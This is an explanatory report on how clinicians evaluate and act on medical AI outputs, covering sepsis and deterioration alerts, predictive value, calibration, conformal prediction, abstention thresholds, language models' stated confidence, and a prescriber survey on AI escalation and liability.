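# How clinicians and patients judge, act on and override medical AI advice

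## What AI tools tell clinicians, and how a decision follows

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) traces it from administrative and monitoring systems of the 1950s and 1960s to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which applied rules to imitate a specialist's diagnostic reasoning. Later systems learned patterns from patient data. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let clinicians and patients ask a medical question in ordinary words and get an answer within seconds.

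The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, lists many forms of clinical decision support, including alerts and reminders, order sets for particular conditions, summaries of patient data, documentation templates and diagnostic support. A tool's output is whatever it presents to its user, and some outputs leave the user more work than others.

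### Kinds of output

Some AI tools interrupt clinicians with alerts. Epic Systems, whose electronic health record many US hospitals use, supplies a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure in response to infection. The model updates its estimate every 15 minutes for patients in the emergency department and on the wards, and alerts clinicians when the risk passes a cut-off. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the model's second version by August 2025.

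A risk score can also stay in the record until somebody opens it. For example, the FDA guidance describes software that gives clinicians an estimate of a patient's chance of future cardiovascular events, based on weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against this software, but it does intend to oversee a version that predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

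An image flag marks part of a scan or assigns it a category, such as "highly suspicious" for a thyroid lump, and whoever performs or reads the scan sees the flag. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* calls a model that only measures or classifies a diagnostic model, and treats it as part of decision support when its result feeds an alert or a treatment suggestion. *Artificial intelligence in thyroid ultrasound* describes thyroid tools with modules that use the risk category to give advice about needle biopsy, when to scan again or referral to a surgeon, though researchers have tested most of these modules only in large specialist hospitals.

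A recommendation names an action. One example in the FDA's guidance is software that proposes a specific antibiotic to the prescriber, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

Chatbots reply in free text to whoever typed the question, who may be a patient. OpenEvidence, a language model tool adapted for clinical use, can summarise medical knowledge, draft a list of possible diagnoses or suggest treatments. Rahdari and colleagues watched twelve clinicians work through difficult written cases with tools of this type. The clinicians gave plenty of detail about the patient but mostly used the chatbot as a reference book. They scanned the reply, took one confirming detail from it and moved on. Free text is also harder to audit than a number. A hospital can compare a year of risk scores with patients' outcomes, but a chatbot's reply may mix sound advice with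 well-written false claims.

Of the outputs AI tools give clinicians, a draft order is the closest to action. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption* dates the release of Epic's AI Charting to February 2026. The feature listens to the consultation, writes the clinician's note and queues up orders, so the clinician has to notice if a drafted order is wrong. A tool's level of autonomy is how far it may go before a person steps in. Epic also has an assistant for patients, Emmie, but the tasks Epic lists for it are appointments and bills, not diagnosis.

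### From patient data to a decision

Another Epic model, the Deterioration Index, estimates which hospital patients are about to get much worse. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, has used it long enough to show the whole process, from the patient's record to care at the bedside.

The tools use routine data such as vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. People measure and enter most of these data, so they can change a result before the tool produces it, by repeating a doubtful blood pressure reading or ordering a missing test. Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour of care if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital system.

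The model turns these data into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Clinicians take no part in these calculations, but a hospital may be able to adjust the model before using it. All four health systems in the sepsis study did so by fine-tuning the model on data from their own past patients.

People choose the cut-off score that triggers an alert. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that an interdisciplinary committee at RWJBarnabas had examined how often alerts fired and for which patients, corrected for oversensitivity, and settled on three bands: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60. Only a red score triggers a message, although a patient who scores 59 is hardly safer than one who scores 60. The system texts red alerts, with the main reason for each, to the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a patient is deteriorating.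 The committee chose not to send them to the attending physician or the bedside nurse, to spare both extra work and to prevent delay.

The team now examines the patient and weighs the score alongside other evidence. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, based on interviews with clinicians in the National Health Service, lists that evidence: history, test results, imaging, expert opinion, the patient's preferences, and the clinician's own experience and intuition. The interviewees thought clinicians should treat an AI output as a prediction with some uncertainty, much as they would an outside opinion. The team may call for intensive care, change the treatment or decide that no action is needed.

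In July 2026 the group and its university partner published results for 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the share of these patients' hospital stays with a rapid response team activation rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk. The study compared the periods before and after the tool arrived, and the hospitals also trained their staff and set up automatic messages as part of the same programme, so the fall cannot be attributed to the score alone. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

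### How many flags are right

Two figures usually describe how well a tool separates people who have a condition from people who don't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. Both are calculated from patients whose true condition is known, but a clinician looking at a flag does not know whether the patient has the condition. The clinician needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people the tool screens.

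Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients:

| | 2% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 20 | 200 |
| of whom flagged | 18 | 180 |
| of whom missed | 2 | 20 |
| Patients without the condition | 980 | 800 |
| of whom flagged wrongly | 98 | 80 |
| of whom left unflagged | 882 | 720 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 18 of 116 (about 16%) | 180 of 260 (about 69%) |

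The tool is identical in both columns. At 2% prevalence there are so many healthy patients that a 10% error rate among them swamps the 18 correct flags. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The term "false positive rate" is ambiguous because people use it both for the share of healthy patients who are flagged and for the share of flags that are wrong. At 2% prevalence, the tool above has a rate of 10% in the first sense and 84% in the second. Health Education England gives the prostate-specific antigen test, a common blood test for prostate cancer, a false positive rate of 75% without stating which sense it means.

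Real sepsis alerts look more like the left-hand column. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital encounters, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, and set each health system's cut-off to catch 60% of cases. Across the health systems, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. This share depended on specificity as well as prevalence. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the least sepsis among the encounters analysed, 1.8%, yet 20% of its flags were correct because its specificity was 96%. At the University of Michigan, where sepsis was more than twice as common, specificity was 83% and 13% of flags were correct. The cut-offs also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 20 would have raised a flag at Michigan but not at Emory.

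These figures may make the model look somewhat better than it is, because an encounter counted as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a live alert can prompt those orders. However, the researchers found that recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after the new model was introduced.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. The figures above count each stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the same Epic model both ways. It found that 14.5% of flags were correct when counted by hospital stay, but only about 4% when counted by individual prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle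 or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. A manager who reads the figure per stay and a nurse who hears every alert can therefore form quite different opinions of the same tool without either being wrong about the numbers.

### A disputed thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, May 2026) argues against relying on clinicians as the safeguard for AI. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. It adds that the same difficulty arises with risk scores in emergency departments and with generative AI in primary care, much of which no regulator has examined, whereas diagnostic AI in radiology is regulated as a medical device.

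*Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, a British consensus statement (Moorthy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), reports that up to 68% of people have a detectable thyroid nodule, that fewer than 10% of nodules are malignant, and that most of those cancers are tiny, grow slowly and rarely affect survival. In the British ultrasound grading, U2 means benign, U3 indeterminate, U4 suspicious and U5 malignant. A needle biopsy is the usual next step from U3 upwards, though clinicians have some discretion with small nodules. A U2 nodule needs a biopsy only if there is another worrying sign, such as a paralysed vocal cord on the same side. The endocrinologist and the tool therefore disagree about whether this nodule belongs in a grade that is usually biopsied.

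Kotan and Evren (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules*, describe how accepting a false high-risk flag can lead to an inconclusive biopsy, then to a repeat biopsy, molecular tests or surgery to reach a diagnosis. An endocrinologist who overrides a high-risk flag, by rejecting or changing the tool's recommendation, has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the flag was correct, the patient's cancer is treated later and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

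In Kotan and Evren's own data, ChatGPT's assessments differed widely from those of radiologists. Given ultrasound images of 1,009 nodules, ChatGPT placed 22.5% in the high-risk categories, whereas radiologists had placed 75.5% there. With the usual size limits applied, 993 nodules qualified for biopsy under the radiologists' categories and 469 under ChatGPT's. All 469 also qualified under the radiologists' categories. This pattern is the reverse of the BMJ case. But every patient in the study had already come for a biopsy, so the study probably excluded any nodule that a clinician had dismissed as a cyst. The investigators also did not record the model version or the exact prompts, so the study cannot be repeated exactly.

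The endocrinologist faces four questions. The first is how certain the flag is. "Highly suspicious" is a category, not a probability, and if one nodule in ten is malignant, even the 90%/90% tool described above would be wrong in half of its flags. The second is how to check the flag. A biopsy is the obvious test, but the endocrinologist thinks it unnecessary, and by Moorthy and colleagues' figures, up to 5% of samples that look benign under the microscope miss a cancer. The third is whether the endocrinologist is allowed to reject the flag, and on whose authority. The fourth is whether to tell the patient that the nodule is a harmless cyst, or that the doctor judges it to be one but a computer has rated it as probable cancer.

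## How certain an AI output is, and how certain it can make a clinician

In the BMJ's example, an endocrinologist is sure that a nodule is a cyst, but an AI tool has rated it highly suspicious. "Certainty" in such a disagreement can mean the score or category the tool reports, the confidence the endocrinologist feels, or how strongly the evidence supports either view.

### Conviction and evidence

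The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) calls a belief psychologically certain when the person who holds it is completely convinced. A belief is epistemically certain when it has the highest possible standing as knowledge. Either can occur without the other. Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. Conversely, a junior doctor may read a heart tracing correctly, for good reasons, and still hesitate.

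Some philosophers have tried to define certainty as being unable to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is only psychological certainty unless people have good reasons for their inability to doubt, in which case those reasons make the belief certain. Similarly, a specialist's long experience supports a diagnosis to the extent that the specialist's past diagnoses turned out right.

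According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemic certainty also depends on a person's epistemic position, which is roughly the evidence that person has. An endocrinologist who has examined the patient's neck and taken a history may therefore have good grounds for a belief when a radiologist with only the images does not.

Hardly any medical belief is completely certain, so epistemic certainty in medicine is a matter of degree and depends on how strongly the available evidence supports a belief. Doctors mostly need something closer to what Descartes called moral certainty, which is enough certainty to act on in ordinary life even though the belief could be false. How much certainty they need depends on the action, so ordering a repeat scan requires less than removing a thyroid.

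The tool's score is a calculated number, not a feeling of certainty or a measure of all the evidence. It can still be evidence about the patient if similar scores have matched earlier patients' outcomes.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Let p̂ be the probability that the model gives a patient, and let Y equal 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The model is calibrated when, for every value p,

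P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

In words, of all the patients given 20%, 20% have the condition, and likewise for every other value. A model can fail this test badly and still put patients in a sensible order. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients one of three probabilities:

| Probability given | Patients | With the condition | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 40% | 300 | 36 | 12% |
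| 80% | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Patients with higher scores have the condition more often. A randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. But the model's probabilities imply 260 cases, when there are only 88. A clinic that biopsied everyone the model scored above 30% would biopsy 400 patients, although only the 100 with the highest scores are in a group whose real risk is that high.

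In this example, the developer can correct the percentages simply by replacing 10%, 40% and 80% with 2%, 12% and 40%, which keeps the patients in the same order. Calibration alone isn't enough either, because a model that gave all 1,000 patients 8.8% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose whom to examine.

Researchers often summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bands, find the gap in each band between the average stated probability and the observed share, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its band. In the table the gaps are 8, 28 and 40 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is about 17 points.

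A model calibrated at one hospital may be miscalibrated at another simply because the prevalence of a condition differs. Suppose that one patient in five at hospital A has a condition, and that half of the patients there with a certain pattern of test results have it. A model calibrated at hospital A gives patients with this pattern a 50% probability of having the condition. At hospital B, only one patient in 20 has the condition. If the pattern occurs in the same share of sick patients at both hospitals, and in the same share of healthy patients, it multiplies the odds of having the condition by four at both. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 at hospital A, but from 1:19 to 4:19 at hospital B. About 17% of hospital B's patients with the pattern therefore have the condition, but the model still gives them 50%.

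The same pattern can also mean different things at different hospitals. If one hospital orders a blood test for nearly everyone and another only for patients who already look very ill, a missing result suggests good health at the second but means little at the first. Hospitals also differ in their scanners and their rules for recording a diagnosis. The very different cut-offs at Michigan and Emory in the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues are a reason to doubt that the same score meant the same risk in both places, although they don't measure calibration directly.

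### From a group to one patient

If a risk score of 20% is well calibrated, one in five patients with that score has the condition, but a clinician can't tell from the score whether a particular patient is one of them.

Calibration cannot show that a probability is the right one for a particular patient, because every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose 10% of a clinic's thyroid nodules are malignant. Model A gives every nodule a 10% probability of malignancy. Model B uses one feature of the scan to give half the nodules 2% and the other half 18%. If 2% and 18% of the nodules in those halves are malignant, both models are perfectly calibrated, yet they give the same patient different probabilities. Model B's figure is the better guide because it draws on more information, but a third model using another feature might divide the patients again.

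In discussing what makes a belief justified, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an admittedly crude example: if a way of forming beliefs has been right 90% of the time, the next belief it produces has a 90% probability of being true. A clinician with no other information about a tool's output could reasonably apply the same rule. But a tool that is right 90% of the time overall may be right 97% of the time on large nodules and 70% on small ones, so the clinician has to decide which accuracy rate to use.

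The clinician usually has other information too. Suppose that, before seeing the flag, the endocrinologist reasonably puts the chance of cancer at 5%. A flag from a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity should raise it to about 32%, which is between "harmless cyst" and "highly suspicious" and far from both. The calculation assumes that the tool's errors are unrelated to whatever made the endocrinologist think of a cyst. If bright spots in the cyst fluid caused the flag, and the endocrinologist recognises them, the flag should count for much less.

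A clinician may also count the same fact twice, for example by lowering a risk score because the patient is young when the score already includes age. A good reason to depart from the score is information the model did not have, such as a family history missing from the record.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose that 5% of patients with a given heart rhythm disorder and medical history have a stroke within a year. A model trained on a million of them would estimate this risk almost exactly, but it still could not predict which patients will have a stroke. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it is inherent in the case, however much data the model has.

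Now suppose the training data included only 20 such patients, one of whom had a stroke. The model may again give 5%, but one stroke among 20 patients is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. This is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. A clinician who sees only "5%" cannot tell the two situations apart.

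Epistemic uncertainty is common in cancer genetics. Sequencing a tumour often turns up a genetic variant that few laboratories have seen, and nobody knows whether it matters. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that the main databases have gaps for rare variants and for underrepresented populations. AI can collect scattered reports and predict a variant's effect, but it cannot replace the missing laboratory experiments. Under the guidelines that laboratories use to classify variants, a computer prediction counts only as supporting evidence, whereas a validated experiment can count as strong evidence. The uncertainty comes from a gap in medical knowledge, so giving the model more of the existing literature would not help much.

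Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or reducible depends on the information available to the model. If a new blood test could identify patients about to have a stroke, some of the uncertainty that had looked aleatoric would turn out to be reducible. Clinicians have to judge whether more information is worth seeking, and from whom. A further test or a specialist may settle a case that is uncertain only because it is unlike the model's training data. When no available information can settle the outcome, the clinician and patient have to choose without knowing it.

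### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. A hospital could apply it, for example, to a model that suggests why patients are short of breath.

1. The hospital sets aside 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the developer did not use in training.
2. For each of them it calculates an error score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 30%, the score is 0.7.
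3. It chooses how often the set may miss, say 10% of the time. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. In general, with n patients and a permitted miss rate α, it takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. For each new patient, the tool then lists every diagnosis whose error score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

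A longer set of diagnoses indicates a harder case. If the model gives a patient a 55% chance of heart failure, 30% of pneumonia and 10% of a clot in the lung, the set contains heart failure and pneumonia, but it contains only heart failure if the model gives that diagnosis 96%.

The guarantee is that, on average, the set contains the true diagnosis at least 90% of the time:

P(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

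The proof assumes that the new patient and the 99 earlier ones were equally likely to appear in any order. The new patient's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or uncalibrated, though a poor model's sets will be long and unhelpful.

The 90% is an average over patients and over possible choices of the 99. With so few, the true rate at a particular hospital could easily be 87% or 93%, and a larger sample narrows that range. More seriously, the method can work badly for one group of patients even when the average is 90%. Suppose 90% of patients have common conditions and 10% have a rare one. If the sets include the correct diagnosis for 95% of the first group but only 45% of the second, the overall rate is still 90%. In the example above, the lung clot,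 which is the diagnosis a doctor would least like to miss, was left out of the set because the model gave it 10%.

A hospital can repeat the procedure separately for each diagnosis or type of patient to give each group its own guarantee, but it needs enough past cases in every group. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual without further assumptions, unless its sets are too long to be useful. The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the earlier ones, so a hospital that uses another hospital's cut-off loses it.

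### Abstention

A tool abstains when it gives no recommendation and passes the case to a person. In the simplest version, the tool calculates a confidence for each case and shows the clinician its recommendation only if that confidence is above a threshold.

Suppose a calibrated tool handles 1,000 cases. It has 95% confidence in 500 of them, of which 475 are right, 80% confidence in 300, of which 240 are right, and 60% confidence in 200, of which 120 are right. A higher threshold prevents errors but withholds more correct answers:

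| Threshold | Cases answered | Wrong answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 165 | 0 |
| 70% | 800 | 85 | 120 |
| 90% | 500 | 25 | 360 |

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* that no single confidence threshold suits every use. How confident a tool should be before it answers, rather than passing the case to a clinician, depends on how much worse a wrong recommendation is than an extra case for the clinician. If it is ten times as bad, the tool should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold falls to about 67%.

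These thresholds rely on the confidence figures being roughly right. An overconfident tool that reports 95% confidence in every output would never abstain at any of them. A tool may also be confident about a patient quite unlike those in its training data, so a threshold on its confidence can miss the cases where abstaining matters most.

### Language models' stated confidence

Researchers can prompt a language model to output a numerical confidence score for its answer. The model generates this score the same way it generates other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the score matches the model's accuracy.

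Boie and colleagues gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 91.1% right and an expected calibration error of 6.3 percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly better calibrated, with 88.6% right and an error of 6.0. Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5, at 90.4%, but overconfident, with an error of 9.4. Averaged across the models, the error ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, a difference that a single figure for all of medicine would hide. The researchers did not check whether the questions in some specialties were harder.

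Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, put 500 questions from the same collection to five models and then made the task harder in two ways. First they added warnings, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The warnings barely changed the models' confidence, but this was not clearly a failure, because the questions were unchanged and accuracy did not fall. Then they replaced the right answer option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

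| Model | Right answers, original questions | Average stated confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" when the right answer was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% |

On the original questions, GPT-5's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, was almost always confident but right only half the time. On the altered questions, where the right answer was missing, GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o, but its average confidence fell to 69%. It gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of these questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A confidence threshold of 80% would therefore have stopped about three-quarters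 of GPT-5's wrong answers and less than a third of GPT-4o's, a difference that abstention rates alone don't show.

The altered questions also imitate missing clinical information imperfectly, because they still described the patient completely and lacked only the correct answer option. The accurate reply would have been "None of these", but the models could not choose it.

Older models did worse in tests of patient communication and nursing knowledge. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) found almost no correlation between models' certainty and their accuracy when they answered radiology questions for patients, and 88.4% of the worst errors were made with high confidence. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or higher out of 10 on 232 of 237 questions, including 67 of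 the 71 it got wrong, so a high score did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The evidence on whether larger models are better calibrated is mixed. Boie and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a lower calibration error than its two smaller versions. But *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested freely downloadable models on questions about medical images and found that all of them were overconfident, with no improvement in larger models.

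Instead of asking a model how certain it is, one can read the probability it calculates for each word or letter as it writes. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 2,487 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The calculated probabilities were more accurate for every model, but the advantage was tiny for GPT-4o, the best model. This method also suits multiple-choice letters better than a paragraph of advice, and ordinary chatbot users do not see the probabilities. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5.

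The newest models in these medical studies, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the best available. Current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a general test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 3,000 open-ended questions in six fields, including health. The questions are factual and no patients are involved, so it is not a clinical test. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly; the rest are partial answers or refusals. A model that answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 60% gives 15 wrong answers and 10 partial answers or refusals.

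The leading models differ widely on this measure. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in November 2026. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Astra second among all models by share of questions answered correctly. A clinician who picks a model for its knowledge may get one that seldom indicates when it lacks the answer.

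### What prescribers want from an uncertain tool

In a Utah pilot programme covering 192 drugs, an AI agent already processes some prescription renewals for chronic conditions. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues argue in *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) that an AI tool which prescribes without a clinician's approval needs three features: a calibrated confidence threshold below which it stops and passes the case on, a display that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and a record of the reasoning behind each decision. They surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners, and 86% already used AI at work.

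Few of them wanted such a tool. Support was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for those with such conditions. Support for new prescriptions of any kind was 5% or less.

The survey then described a tool that automatically halts and sends a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold, and 67.4% said they would not permit AI prescribing without this. These clinicians considered calibrated escalation necessary, but they would not necessarily accept AI prescribing that had it. Respondents also rated safety on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "about the same" as a tool that never escalates. A tool with calibrated escalation scored 3.71 and one with uncalibrated escalation scored 2.06, so on average they thought unreliable escalation was less safe than none. They disagreed about who should set the threshold. In total,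 59.5% chose regulators, independent boards or similar bodies, and 5.3% chose AI companies.

LaRocco and colleagues used two vignettes, one for each kind of uncertainty, to ask what a clinician should see when a tool escalates a case. In the aleatoric vignette, several drugs were defensible and the evidence did not clearly favour one. In the epistemic vignette, the tool's training data contained few patients like this one. About 60% of respondents thought the two situations called for fundamentally different approaches, and 22.7% would have treated them alike.

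| What the clinician should see | Aleatoric vignette | Epistemic vignette |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drug options, with the tool's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only (abstention) | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues recommend that a tool show no recommendation under epistemic uncertainty, because clinicians might accept an answer that has no sound basis. Their respondents' preferences shifted in that direction, but more than a third still wanted to see the options. The aleatoric vignette also includes some epistemic uncertainty, a gap in medical knowledge, because if the evidence does not favour one drug, a trial comparing the drugs might show which is better.

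The last questions concerned responsibility in four scenarios where an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two scenarios, the agent told the clinician nothing and did not escalate the case. In the other two, it reported its confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician agreed with it and wrote down why. The AI's confidence was low in one scenario of each pair and high in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, regulator, health system, clinician and patient from 0 to 5.

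On average, respondents assigned more responsibility to the three organisations than to the two individuals in every scenario. The difference was least clear when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. When the agent did not escalate, the AI organisation's responsibility rating was 0.29 points higher if the agent had been highly confident than if it had not. When the agent did escalate, the clinician's rating was 0.16 points lower if the agent had been highly confident. Respondents assigned the patient the least responsibility throughout, although they knew the patient had consented to the use of AI.

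LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when a tool tells them how uncertain it is. The scenarios cannot establish this, because whenever the agent reported its confidence, the clinician also reviewed and approved the prescription. Respondents may simply have held the clinician responsible for that approval. Averaging the clinician with the patient, whom hardly anyone blamed, also weakens the comparison between organisations and individuals by lowering the individuals' score. The responses are opinions about fairness, mostly from people who might be sued, and courts may assign malpractice liability quite differently.

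Most respondents came from a single university-linked hospital system, so the percentages may not hold for other US prescribers. LaRocco and colleagues also suspect that clinicians hostile to AI were more likely to reply. The survey did not test what clinicians would accept with only a few minutes to review an unfamiliar patient. Many written comments were about being blamed for the tool's mistakes, and one respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

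LaRocco and colleagues also consider the objection that real patients often present both kinds of uncertainty at once, and that confidence figures may be too unstable to control a prescription. A regulator could instead limit such tools to a short list of low-risk tasks. They reply that the two kinds of uncertainty need not be separated perfectly, but that a tool that acts alone needs some signal, for each decision, of when to stop. They accept that a tool meeting their conditions would look more like closely supervised decision support than an independent prescriber.

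## Judging whether a particular output is right

The endocrinologist with the disputed thyroid nodule could have four kinds of reasons to accept the tool's flag. The tool may supply an explanation, such as a heat map of the areas of the scan that most influenced its rating. It may have a good track record on similar nodules. Other evidence may support the flag, such as an earlier scan in which the nodule was smaller. The endocrinologist can also examine the patient again with the flag in mind.

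The tool's track record shows how often it is right about similar nodules, but not whether it is wrong about this one. An accurate explanation might expose a mistake if the endocrinologist can interpret it. Agreement with other evidence counts for more when that evidence is unlikely to share the tool's errors, so a second AI reading of the same image adds less than a biopsy. A new examination can pick up what the image doesn't show, but by then the AI's flag may influence what the endocrinologist notices.

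Interviews in Toronto give some idea of how clinicians prefer to judge a model's output. Ten physicians, three nurses, two respiratory therapists and a machine learning specialist planned the care of a hypothetical four-month-old on a ventilator. They then saw a simulated model's estimate that the infant had a 60% chance of coming off the ventilator successfully. All considered the bedside examination essential, and they trusted measurements less the further these were from the patient. They most consistently wanted to know how well the model had performed on patients in their own unit. Regulatory approval reassured some a little, while others thought it far too low a standard. Nearly all would have liked to know how the model had reached its estimate, but many were only curious and didn't need to know this to use it.

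### The argument that clinicians must understand an output

Many AI tools are black boxes. People can inspect what goes in and what comes out, but the model in between may have millions of parameters, far too many for anyone to follow. The argument against relying on such a tool goes roughly like this:

1. A clinician should act on an output only with good reason to think it right for this patient.
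2. Even a good tool is sometimes wrong, so the clinician has good reason only if able to tell whether the tool has gone wrong in this case.
3. To tell that, the clinician must understand how the output arose.
4. Nobody can understand how a black box's output arose.
5. A clinician should therefore not act on a black box's output.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, list three problems, taken from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, that make this argument attractive. Clinicians who don't know the basis of an output may be unable to justify accepting it, to notice that bias or a misleading cue produced it, or to settle a disagreement with it rationally. For example, the thyroid tool might have learned to associate cancer with images from one make of scanner because a cancer clinic in its training data used that make. An endocrinologist who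 knew this would discount the flag, but the flag alone doesn't reveal it.

Clinicians are also held responsible for AI-assisted decisions. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* calls this "ethically strained" when they cannot realistically question the output. Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that physicians who cannot explain a decision give their patients less effective and less respectful care, even if the tool is reliable. Chan would allow black-box tools only for patients in desperate situations, or where the physician can confirm the output independently, as a writer can check a spellchecker's suggestions.

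Steps 2 and 3 are the weak ones. Step 2 sets a stricter standard than medicine usually requires. A doctor has good reason to believe a laboratory's potassium result, even without being able to tell whether it is one of the few the laboratory got wrong. Step 3 leaves out other ways to find an error. A biopsy can show that a flag was false even if nobody learns what caused it, and Chan already concedes this point with the spellchecker exception.

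### The reliabilist reply

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this view to medical AI. They proposed that clinicians decide whether they are justified in believing a system's output by using indicators of its reliability that don't require knowing how it works internally.

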